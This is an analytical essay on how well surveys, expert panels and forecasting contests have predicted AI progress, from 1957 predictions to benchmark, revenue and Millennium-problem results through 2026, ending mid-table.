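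The literal meaning of the questions makes the gap harder to explain. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that "every task" is a very high bar, well above most tasks or all intellectual tasks. Respondents who read the questions literally should have predicted HLMI at the same time as full automation of labour, or later.

Differences between the two groups of respondents can't explain the gap either, because AI Impacts assigned people to the questions at random and the gap has appeared in all four surveys. The gap also doesn't come from the curve fitting, since it appears in the raw answers. Among people who received fixed probabilities in 2023, the median raw answer for a 50% chance was 20 years for HLMI and 70 years for full automation of labour.

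Another possible explanation for the gap is that only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". Forecasters who fear a war or an economic collapse would give later dates if they weren't told to set those fears aside. Among respondents given fixed years, the average chance of HLMI within 20 years was 34.7%, and the average chance of full automation of labour was 12.3%. If the two milestones are the same event and a disruption would rule it out for those 20 years, the chance of avoiding a disruption would have to be 12.3 divided by 34.7, or about 35%, to explain the whole gap. Respondents would need to think a major disruption to science within 20 years about 65% likely, and more than that if the milestone could still arrive after one. That seems far too pessimistic for a typical AI researcher, though some may believe it, so the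 instruction probably explains only a small part of the gap.

The order of the questions is a more likely explanation for the gap. Before asking people when they expect full automation of labour, AI Impacts asks them about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. It also asks them to name an occupation that machines would be among the last to take over, and to estimate when that would happen. They therefore have a hard case in mind when they reach the main question. People asked about HLMI get no such prompt and may picture a typical task. This explanation is plausible but untested, and AI Impacts could test it by giving the same introduction to a random half of each group.

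Forecasts also depend on whether a survey asks for years or for probabilities. In 2023, respondents who were given fixed probabilities and asked for years put HLMI 17 years away, in 2040, while those who were given fixed years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away, in 2057.

| Time from the 2023 survey | Chance of HLMI implied by the fixed-probability answers | Median answer when asked about that year |
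|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 24% | 10% |
| 20 years | 50% | 30% |
| 40 years | 81% | 50% |

Respondents might treat the years they are offered as a sensible range and spread their probabilities across it, but they clearly respond to the milestone too. For full automation of labour, the median answers at 10, 20 and 50 years were 0%, 2% and 10%, far below the answers for HLMI.

The published date of 2047 combines both groups, so it partly reflects the decision to make them the same size. Asking about fixed years rather than fixed probabilities moves the date by 17 years, more than the HLMI date has ever moved from one survey to the next. The change over time is more trustworthy than the date itself because the wording stayed the same. Even the fixed-years group in 2023 expected a shorter wait than the two groups combined did in 2022.

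AI Impacts also asked respondents how much of the way to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered while they worked in it. Projecting that rate forward gives a median of 19 years, which is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for full automation of labour. This gives the earlier date some support. However, the projection assumes a constant pace and covers one area at a time, while both milestones depend on the slowest area.

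Adamczewski looked at 20 works that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that gave a date for HLMI or full automation of labour. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. This is partly why he merges the two questions into one curve. The merged median of 2073 is a compromise between two wordings, so it shouldn't be read as what experts believe, but using it prevents people from quoting only the date they like.

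### Who is missing from the answers

For its 2024 survey, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%, compared with 15% in 2023. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of the replies after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. Grace defends the method by citing an analysis of 199 surveys that would predict a rate of around 10% for a mailing of this size, and a comparable survey of AI researchers that had a 4% response rate.

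A low response rate does little harm if the people who reply think like the people who don't. AI Impacts found some differences in 2023. Researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia were less likely to respond and expected HLMI sooner, so their lower response rate makes the published date slightly too late. People who work on the dangers of AI are probably more likely to respond. Grace argues that there are few of them, because only 10.3% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. In her strongest check, she excluded everyone who had given the subject more than a little thought, and the median estimate of the risk of human extinction or similar didn't change. This supports the risk estimate but doesn't show that the dates would also have stayed the same.

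Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because their employers now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its list. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, in which those from universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those from the companies. This suggests that a sample with more company staff would probably give earlier dates.

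The correction might still be small. Suppose company researchers should make up ten percentage points more of the sample, and they would give HLMI an 80% chance by 2042 where others give 50%. Adding them would raise the combined probability for 2042 by only three points. Their absence matters much more if they know something that others don't, such as unpublished results. Their answers should then get extra weight, which is impossible in a survey that counts everyone equally.

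### A standing panel

The Forecasting Research Institute chooses the panellists for LEAP, who include leading AI scientists, people from industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. It also puts the same questions to members of the public for comparison. Because the panellists stay on, the institute can see whether individuals change their minds, whereas AI Impacts mostly compares different groups of respondents. Some of the questions have near dates, so those forecasts can be checked soon. In the round of April and May 2026, for example, the median expert expected that by 2030 an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median member of the public 2037.

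HLMI is a harder milestone than the panel's AGI, which is limited to non-physical work and may cost up to five times as much as human labour. Yet the panel's median date for AGI is 2050, eight years after the HLMI date from AI Impacts, even though the panel answered 16 months later and had seen more progress. Part of the reason may be that AI Impacts asks when something becomes feasible, while the institute asks about a product on sale. The two groups also have different members. Still, the order of the dates (2042 for HLMI, 2050 for the panel's AGI and 2098 for full automation of labour) doesn't follow the difficulty of the milestones.

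### Working out the panel's forecast

The panel's probabilities assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thinks is 80% likely. Multiplying each probability by 0.8 removes that assumption.

| Year | Chance of AGI by then, if it arrives before 2100 | Chance without the condition |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| around 2057 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
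| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The 2057 figure comes from assuming that the probability rises steadily between 2050 and 2065, so removing the condition makes the median date about seven years later.

Even this is only an approximation, because the 80% and the 2050 are separate medians and may come from different people. Three imaginary panellists might put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 95%, 80% and 40%. They might then put the chance that it arrives by 2050, if it arrives before 2100, at 90%, 50% and 30%, not necessarily in the same order. The two medians are 80% and 50% in any order, and their product is 40%, but the true median chance of AGI by 2050 depends on who gave which answer.

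| Who gives which conditional answer | Panellist A (95%) | Panellist B (80%) | Panellist C (40%) | Median chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 90%, B 50%, C 30% | 85.5% | 40% | 12% | 40% |
| A 50%, B 90%, C 30% | 47.5% | 72% | 12% | 47.5% |
| A 90%, B 30%, C 50% | 85.5% | 24% | 20% | 24% |

Multiplying the medians gives the right result in the top row, where the people most confident of AGI also expect it soonest. That pattern is plausible for a real panel, so 40% is a reasonable estimate. To get the exact figure, the institute would have to multiply each person's answers before taking the median.

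The panel also expects AI to have very large effects sooner than its date for AGI might suggest. The institute asked where AI would rank by 2040 on a scale of technological importance. On average, experts gave a 24% chance that it would rank with agriculture and an 11% chance that it would be comparable to the rise of humans. Together, that is a 35% chance that AI will be at least as important as agriculture, compared with roughly 20% for AGI by 2039. Averages and medians aren't strictly comparable, and a few very confident people can pull an average up. But the figures are consistent with the view that AI could transform the world before it meets the panel's definition of AGI.

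The institute also found that about half of the variation in its forecasts comes from individual experts' own uncertainty and about half from disagreement between them. The calculation uses the fact that the variance of a pooled forecast equals the average variance of the individual forecasts plus the variance of their means. Suppose half of a panel centres its forecasts on 2040 and half on 2060, and each forecast has a standard deviation of 10 years. Individual uncertainty contributes 100 to the variance and disagreement another 100, so the pooled standard deviation is the square root of 200, or about 14 years. If the panel then agreed completely on a central date, the standard deviation would fall only to 10 years, so most of the spread would remain.

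### When a vote becomes a probability

The institute misdescribed one of its questions when it published the panel's first results. *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel, said that the average expert saw a 28% chance of slow AI progress by 2030 and a 23% chance of "rapid" progress, a scenario in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. The question had asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would choose each scenario as the best match for reality. A reader pointed out the error in the comments, and the institute corrected the wording.

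The share of panellists a forecaster expects to choose "rapid" can be very different from the probability she gives to rapid progress. A panellist may be certain that progress will be moderate and also certain that 23% of her colleagues will call it rapid. She would answer 23% even though she gives rapid progress no chance. Another panellist may think there is a 23% chance that progress will be so obviously rapid that every panellist says so, and a 77% chance that none will. He would also answer 23%, which in his case is the probability he gives to rapid progress. If a forecaster expects an average share of 23%, the chance she gives to at least half of the panel choosing "rapid" could be anywhere from zero to 46%.

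The AGI question avoids this mistake because panellists give the probability that more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. But the question is still about a vote, which could come years after a system first meets the definition if the panellists argue over whether it does.

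## Forecasts that expected too little

Nobody can score forecasts of AGI yet, but five sets of shorter-term forecasts, made between 2021 and 2025, now have results. These forecasts covered test scores, revenue and famous problems in mathematics. The forecasters were sometimes close and occasionally too optimistic, but their biggest errors were underestimates.

### Test scores from 2021 to 2023

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Forecasters competed for prize money by predicting the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems) by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. One benchmark, MATH, consists of problems from contests for top American high-school mathematicians. Another, MMLU, is a multiple-choice test covering subjects from school to postgraduate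 level.

| Benchmark | Best score in 2021 | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 44% | 57.1% | 68% |

Both results fell in the far tail of the forecasters' distributions. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, the forecasters had considered any MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely. They forecast a score above 50%, but not until June 2025. Steinhardt had expected slower progress on MATH than they did, and he believes most of his colleagues expected even slower progress.

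The contest's rules explain some of this, because Hypermind limited how wide a distribution a forecaster could enter, which made some forecasts too narrow. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, for a MATH forecast without that limit. The score of 50.3% was at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026, so they too would have found it very surprising in 2022.

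Timing also made the error look worse. Google released Minerva, the model that scored 50.3%, on the day the forecasts came due. The previous record was about 7%, so if Google had waited a day, the forecasts for 2022 would have been slightly too high. The forecasts for a year later would still have been far too low, since the record by then was 69.6%.

In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts of the MATH and MMLU scores for June 2023, in the form of probability distributions. Both results fell near the middle of his distributions, with the MATH score at the 41st percentile and the MMLU score, 86.4%, at the 66th. He had listed specific ways developers could improve their systems and estimated how much each might add, though he forgot that larger models are usually also trained on more data.

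Two good results can't show that someone is well calibrated. But Hypermind's forecasters, who had an extra month of information, missed the MMLU result badly for a second time. Steinhardt had pointed out that their median for June 2023, then 72.5%, was below the 74.2% he thought developers could reach by combining the methods behind two existing models.

Researchers also failed to predict advances that these benchmarks didn't measure. AI Impacts ran its 2022 survey a few months before the release of ChatGPT, and respondents thought AI was years away from writing a high-school history essay, which it could do within months. Planned Obsolescence found that respondents to the 2016 survey had been reasonably well calibrated, but they too had expected slower progress in language and programming than occurred.

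### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much broader exercise in 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and specialists answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions that have resolved so far. Participants had given low probabilities to what happened in AI.

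| What happened | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score AI reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score AI reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Better language models raised all four results together, so the table shows something closer to one large surprise than four separate ones. If the outcomes had been independent, the chance of all four would have been about 1 in 500 by the experts' figures and 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters'. MATH and MMLU were also the benchmarks in Steinhardt's contest, so the two records overlap.

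In the tournament's opening stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile forecast for the MATH score in 2024 was 55%. Minerva came within five points of that in the summer of 2022. Their tendency to underestimate progress seems to have been specific to AI, because they were about as accurate as the experts across all 38 questions.

The Olympiad result was the least expected of the four. In July 2025, Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, doubted in *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) that this was much of an advance. It relied on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, whose scale runs up to 50. The five solved problems were rated 25 or less and the unsolved one 50. Google's systems had already solved a problem rated 40 in 2024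 and one rated 30 in spring 2025. The 2025 exam had no problem rated between 25 and 50, so it couldn't show whether the new models had gone beyond the level of the earlier systems.

Epoch AI credits the models with greater reliability. Each had a single attempt and produced five proofs without a logical gap, while the best publicly available model needed several attempts to solve one of the medium problems. An unusually favorable set of problems probably helped both companies win gold that year.

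This argument does little to defend the forecasts from 2022, however. The claim is that AI had reached roughly gold-medal level by the spring of 2025, rather than suddenly in July. Either way, superforecasters who gave gold a 2.3% chance by the end of 2025 underestimated how far AI would come in three years.

### A survey on progress in 2025

A group of forecasters who expected very fast progress did better over a shorter period. Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to predict the state of AI a year later. It recruited most of the 421 respondents through its newsletter and posts on X. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, far sooner than the researchers in AI Impacts' surveys. Epoch AI analysed the results.

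| Benchmark | What it tests | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | Professional cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software faults | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |

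The forecast for FrontierMath looks almost perfect, but many respondents answered after OpenAI announced, while the survey was open, that its reasoning model o3 had scored 24%. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, people who answered before the announcement gave a median forecast for the end of 2025 that was lower than the score OpenAI announced within weeks. Those who answered later gave much higher forecasts, and so they predicted the rest of the year well.

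The forecasts for Cybench had the largest error. Epoch AI identified two likely reasons from the few dozen respondents who explained their answers. Some stressed how hard the tasks were and didn't extend the existing trend. Others thought AI companies would avoid reporting high scores, because skill at breaking into computer systems might attract scrutiny. The second group may have had a fair idea of AI's abilities but misjudged what the companies would report.

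Respondents also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. Many had argued that models would struggle to invent new threats. They were probably right, but OpenAI's high rating also applied to any model that meaningfully helped people with basic training create a known threat.

The respondents' forecast of revenue was worse than any of their forecasts of test scores. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents who gave reasons assumed revenue would double or triple, but it grew to about 4.8 times its 2024 level. Tripling the correct starting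 figure gives $19.2 billion, so the outdated figure explains only a small part of the error.

Survey respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 gave higher forecasts for the benchmarks than other respondents, but their overall accuracy was about the same.

### The expert panel's first results

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) notes that most forecasts by LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, fell far short of what the heads of AI companies predicted. In October 2026, Todd, who had joined the panel in August 2025, reviewed his own forecasts and the panel's.

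He expected the best FrontierMath score to be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, higher than most panellists did. The best score was about 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also forecast a best score of 23% at the end of 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark. That was well above the average forecast among experts, superforecasters and the public, but the best score had already reached 53% by the end of 2025.

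Revenue again grew faster than people expected. The panel's superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. Even the scenario *AI 2027* put its largest AI company's revenue at only $38 billion for September 2026, when Anthropic's annualised revenue was around $65 billion. Other errors were smaller. Most panellists expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the result was 5.7%. They also expected that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a person three hours 80% of the time, and it reached that level in April.

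Todd counts two of his own forecasts, for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, as clear misses, both much too low. The outcomes for three others fell within his stated intervals or seem likely to. He graded himself on only five questions, so these results are weak evidence of his general calibration. The comparison with the rest of the panel is more useful, because he expected faster progress than most of them and was still too low on both benchmarks. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

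### A famous problem in mathematics

The longest gap between a forecast and the event was in mathematics. Todd reports that in the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median date for AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for each of the seven Millennium Prize problems since 2000. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* gives the previous survey's answer as 27 years, or 2050 counting from 2023, so researchers had moved the date about four years later. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

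On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal system had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth. According to OpenAI's proof, a fluid can start at rest and reach infinite speed in a finite time. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains that the proof uses an outside force to push the fluid, which the official statement of the problem allows.

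OpenAI published a 166-page written proof and a version in Lean, a programming language for proofs. Lean compiles a proof only if every step follows from the steps before it. The code compiled, and Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, told NPR in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that mathematicians seem to agree the result is correct. But they have found the written proof almost unreadable.

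If the code compiles, it proves the statement at the top of the file. People still have to check that this statement expresses the right problem, and anyone who wants to rely on the written proof has to compare it with the code. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) made that comparison in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* and found that the two differ.

In a simple first example, a chatbot was given a false proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where the expression is 1. Asked to write this argument in Lean, the chatbot used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and the code compiled. A reader who saw only that the code compiled might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

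OpenAI's written proof and Lean code for Navier–Stokes also differ. At one point the written proof limits the size of a function's derivatives by using derivatives four orders higher, but the code needs derivatives five orders higher and so proves a weaker estimate. Elsewhere the code reaches a different bound by a substantially different argument. Bastounis and colleagues say the code doesn't verify the written proof, but they don't claim the proof is wrong. In Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen says he thinks the code does contain a solution to the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

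A correct proof in Lean is enough to resolve the forecast, because researchers had predicted when AI would solve such a problem, not when people would understand the solution. The Clay institute said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" but that it would take its time reviewing it. It considers a solution for the prize only after the solution has been in print for two years and mathematicians generally accept it. OpenAI has said it doesn't intend to claim the prize.

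Since then, mathematicians and AI companies have announced results on three more questions connected with the Millennium problems. On 26 October OpenAI said it had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, is mathematically sound, which is half of another Millennium problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists checked that OpenAI's Lean code matched this half of the problem and accepted the result, although they don't claim to fully understand the written proof. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, developed with the company's Claude model. He and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also claimed a version of the Navier–Stokes result that needs no outside force.

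| Claim | What outsiders have confirmed | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force | The Lean code compiles, and mathematicians broadly accept the result | A check of the written proof, and the Clay institute's review |
| Yang–Mills theory is sound | The Lean code matches this half of the problem | A public written proof, and the other half of the problem |
| Riemann hypothesis | The Lean code states the hypothesis correctly and proves it | A complete account that people can read |
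| Navier–Stokes with no outside force | Nothing yet | Numerical data that a key step depends on |

The Riemann result is the hardest of these to reconcile with a median forecast of 2054. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the organisation that develops Lean and the one that supports its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof within a day. By early December, the Clay institute hadn't decided whether to award the prize.

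Mathematicians contributed to these results. Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis, though he says Claude then went well beyond him. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that OpenAI's paper acknowledges collaboration between mathematicians and AI models. Mathematicians had also expected Navier–Stokes to be the next Millennium problem to be solved, and Buckmaster suspects that OpenAI knew more about his unpublished approach than it admitted. OpenAI denies that its system used his work. AI reached the survey's milestone about 28 years early if supplying the decisive steps is enough, but it may not have reached it yet if AI has to work without mathematicians.

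Describing the error as a gap of 28 years makes the forecast sound worse than a probability would. The institute's panel also forecast whether AI would solve a Millennium problem or substantially help to solve one. The median expert gave this a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. People who expected the event in the 2030s therefore still gave a 10% chance to roughly what happened. This was a different group answering an easier question, so we can't infer from its figures what probability the surveyed researchers would have given to 2026.

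### Why the forecasts were too low

The simplest cause is that some people didn't extend the existing trend. Several respondents, for example, judged Cybench hard and predicted a modest gain. In the 2022 tournament, individual participants failed to beat a simple algorithm that, for every question, continued the current trend. Even the median of the group's forecasts didn't clearly beat it. The Forecasting Research Institute cautions that many of the 38 questions concerned things that change slowly, which made them easier for the algorithm to predict.

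In 2021, extending the trend would have led forecasters to expect too little progress on the MATH benchmark. The benchmark's creators had found that scores rose very slowly as models grew, and they thought that substantial progress would need better algorithms. Minerva then raised the record from about 7% to 50% after extra training on mathematical text. To anticipate this, a forecaster would have had to allow for a sudden jump, perhaps because AI had improved quickly on earlier benchmarks once researchers began to work on them.

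When a trend changes speed, forecasters have to decide whether the new speed will last. Todd says this was a big reason for his low forecasts. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would continue or return to the older one, so he often chose a figure about halfway between the two.

Suppose that some measure of AI's ability used to double every eight months and now doubles every four. Over two years, it will grow by a factor of 8 at the old rate and 64 at the new one. A forecaster who averages the two rates will predict four and a half doublings, or growth by a factor of about 23. If the new rate continues, her forecast will be too low by a factor of nearly three. It may still have been reasonable, since the old rate could have returned and made it too high by a similar factor. But her interval should include both 8 and 64, because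 a narrow one around 23 would miss both outcomes.

The last cause Todd describes is a mistake about scale. He hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who counts percentage points would equate it with a rise from 10% to 12%.

**Log-odds** can measure these steps. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a score of 20% gives odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which here is ln(0.25), or about −1.39.

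| Change in score | Percentage points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 2 | 0.71 |
| 10% to 20% | 10 | 0.81 |
| 10% to 12% | 2 | 0.20 |

This scale suits benchmarks because their problems vary in difficulty. If most problems are of medium difficulty and a few are very easy or very hard, a steadily improving system will gain points slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few unsolved problems remain. If the difficulties follow a logistic distribution, which is a type of bell curve, steady improvement gives a straight line in log-odds, though real benchmarks match this only roughly.

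The choice of scale makes a large difference within a few years. Suppose the best score on a new benchmark rises from 2% to 4% in six months. One forecaster adds two percentage points every six months after that, and another adds 0.71 to the log-odds.

| Time after the 4% score | Forecast in percentage points | Forecast in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8% | 15% |
| 2 years | 12% | 42% |
| 3 years | 16% | 75% |
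| 4 years | 20% | 93% |

Both forecasters have extended the trend, but the first expects the benchmark to still be hard after four years, while the second expects AI to have nearly solved it by then.

Log-odds don't remove the need for judgement, as the scores on FrontierMath show.

| Date | Best score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024, before o3 | 2.0% | −3.89 |
| Late 2024, after o3 | 24% | −1.15 |
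| End of 2025 | 40.7% | −0.38 |
| September 2026 | 94% | 2.75 |

After o3's jump, the log-odds rose by only 0.78 in all of 2025, and then by 3.13 in about nine months. A forecaster at the end of 2025 who continued the line from o3's score would have predicted about 55% for September 2026. If she had started from the 2.0% before o3, treating the jump as part of the trend, she would have predicted about 91%, close to the 94% that AI reached. She could not have been sure which starting point was right. Todd faced the same difficulty in choosing between an old trend and a new one.

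A mistake about scale can't explain every low forecast either, because some were far too low on both scales. Hypermind's forecasters expected the log-odds on MATH to rise by 0.67 in the first year, but the actual rise was 2.61. For Cybench, the AI Digest respondents expected a rise of 1.11, and the actual rise was 2.14.

Forecasters may also have underestimated what companies would spend. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters both expected the most expensive training run in 2030 to cost about $100 million to $180 million. Planned Obsolescence replied in 2023 that the largest run would probably cost more than $1 billion by 2025. The question doesn't resolve until 2030, but people who expect low spending will tend to expect weaker models, even if they understand exactly how spending affects ability.

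Part of the pattern comes from the choice of questions. Organisers tend to ask about new benchmarks on which AI does badly. A score that starts at 2% can rise by 98 points, so it can exceed a low forecast by much more than it can fall short of it. Organisers also ask mostly about mathematics and programming, where AI has improved fastest. Steinhardt's contest included a different kind of benchmark, which uses images altered slightly to fool the AI system. Forecasters expected a best score of 70.4% on it for June 2022, but the actual best score was lower.

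## Forecasts that expected too much

The forecasts that were too low were mostly about test scores and revenue in the 2020s. Over a longer period, and on other questions, experts have often expected too much.

### The first ten-year predictions

In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", unless the rules barred it from competing. In the same lecture, quoted in Conversable Economist (2020), they predicted that within those ten years a computer would also "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" and write music that critics admired. They expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs, or statements about them, in the same period.

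The chess prediction came true after 40 years, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The theorem prediction took about as long if one counts the Robbins conjecture, an open question in algebra that a program settled in 1996. It took nearly 70 years if the theorem has to be as important as the results of 2026. Psychologists still don't write most of their theories as programs.

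Simon and Newell had some evidence. One program could find proofs in logic, another had learned to tell two printed characters apart, and a third played decent checkers. But they admitted that there were still very few such programs. The programs also worked on small problems. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking one more move ahead for each side multiplies the positions to consider by more than a thousand. A program that copes with a simple game may therefore be far from champion level at a harder one.

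Simon never disowned the predictions. In an email exchange (Rapaport and Simon 1998), he called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. They were partly right about what computers would eventually do, but the chess prediction took four times as long to come true as he had forecast.

Predictions of general intelligence went further. In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines*, an online timeline of failed forecasts, includes Minsky's prediction, but he later insisted that the magazine had misquoted him, so Simon's is the more reliable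 example.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

A few famous quotations can't show what most people expected. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used a database of 257 AI predictions made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, using the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range.

The predicted dates often differed by 50 years or more. Of the 95 predictions, 34 placed AI 16 to 25 years away, the most common range. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and they had also placed AI a similar number of years away. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the joke that experts predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They rejected the idea because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

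Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding was that experts and non-experts predicted similar dates. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) showed that this finding rests on a misread spreadsheet, and both men agree. They had apparently mistaken a column about how people reached their predictions for a record of who was an expert. Ray Kurzweil and I. J. Good were each counted as both an expert and a non-expert. Sarma and colleagues still repeated the finding in 2026 without the correction.

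Armstrong then compared the groups properly, though he called the data "incredibly sparse".

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| People working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

People working on AGI gave the earliest dates. They may have known more than the others, or they may have chosen the field because they already thought AGI was near.

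Muehlhauser (2016) asked whether forecasters today should adjust their dates to correct for earlier hype. The failed predictions support a smaller correction than they seem to, because until an event happens, only forecasts that were too early can be shown to be wrong. Suppose that ten people in 1970 predict some milestone, one for each decade from 1980 to 2070, and that it arrives in 2025. Five guessed too early and five too late, so the group had no bias. But anyone who checked in 2012 would have found four failed predictions, all too early, and no successes.

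### Promises with a deadline

More recent predictions often name a product or a profession, which makes them easier to check. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now" because deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. By 2025, American hospitals were short of radiologists and training programmes offered a record number of places. Hinton told *The New York Times* that year that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but right about the direction. Radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, so software that reads scans well does only part of their job.

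Car makers and taxi companies made similar mistakes. According to Keenable, Carlos Ghosn of Renault-Nissan promised self-driving cars by the end of the 2010s, and Mark Fields of Ford promised to have cars without pedals on the streets by 2021. John Zimmer of the ride company Lyft thought private car ownership would nearly end in major American cities by 2025. By then Waymo's driverless cars were carrying paying passengers in several American cities, but most Americans still drove their own cars.

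Elon Musk has repeatedly put AGI about a year away. Asked in May 2024 how long it would take, he answered "Next year," according to Intelligibberish's *The Prediction Reckoning* (2026). By early 2026 he expected it by the end of that year, Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) reports. He also predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. The review *2025 in AI predictions* judged this mostly false but hard to evaluate, because AI's abilities are uneven.

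Intelligibberish calls such predictions marketing, since they bring headlines and investment whether or not they come true. This incentive is a good reason to expect company leaders' dates to be too early, but it doesn't show by how much. Lists of failed predictions don't help much either, because the people who compile them look for failures.

### Whose code?

In March 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, or by September at the latest. Keenable finds that even the highest public figures for AI's share of code at major technology companies are 25–30%, far below his forecast.

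However, Anthropic, Amodei's own company, reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its products in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Intelligibberish complains that Amodei's claim "quietly became 'at Anthropic'" once its deadline had passed. On the code-hosting site GitHub, by contrast, about 4% of commits (saved sets of changes) came from Anthropic's coding tool, according to METR (2026).

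| Code counted | AI's share | What it means for the prediction |
|---|---|---|
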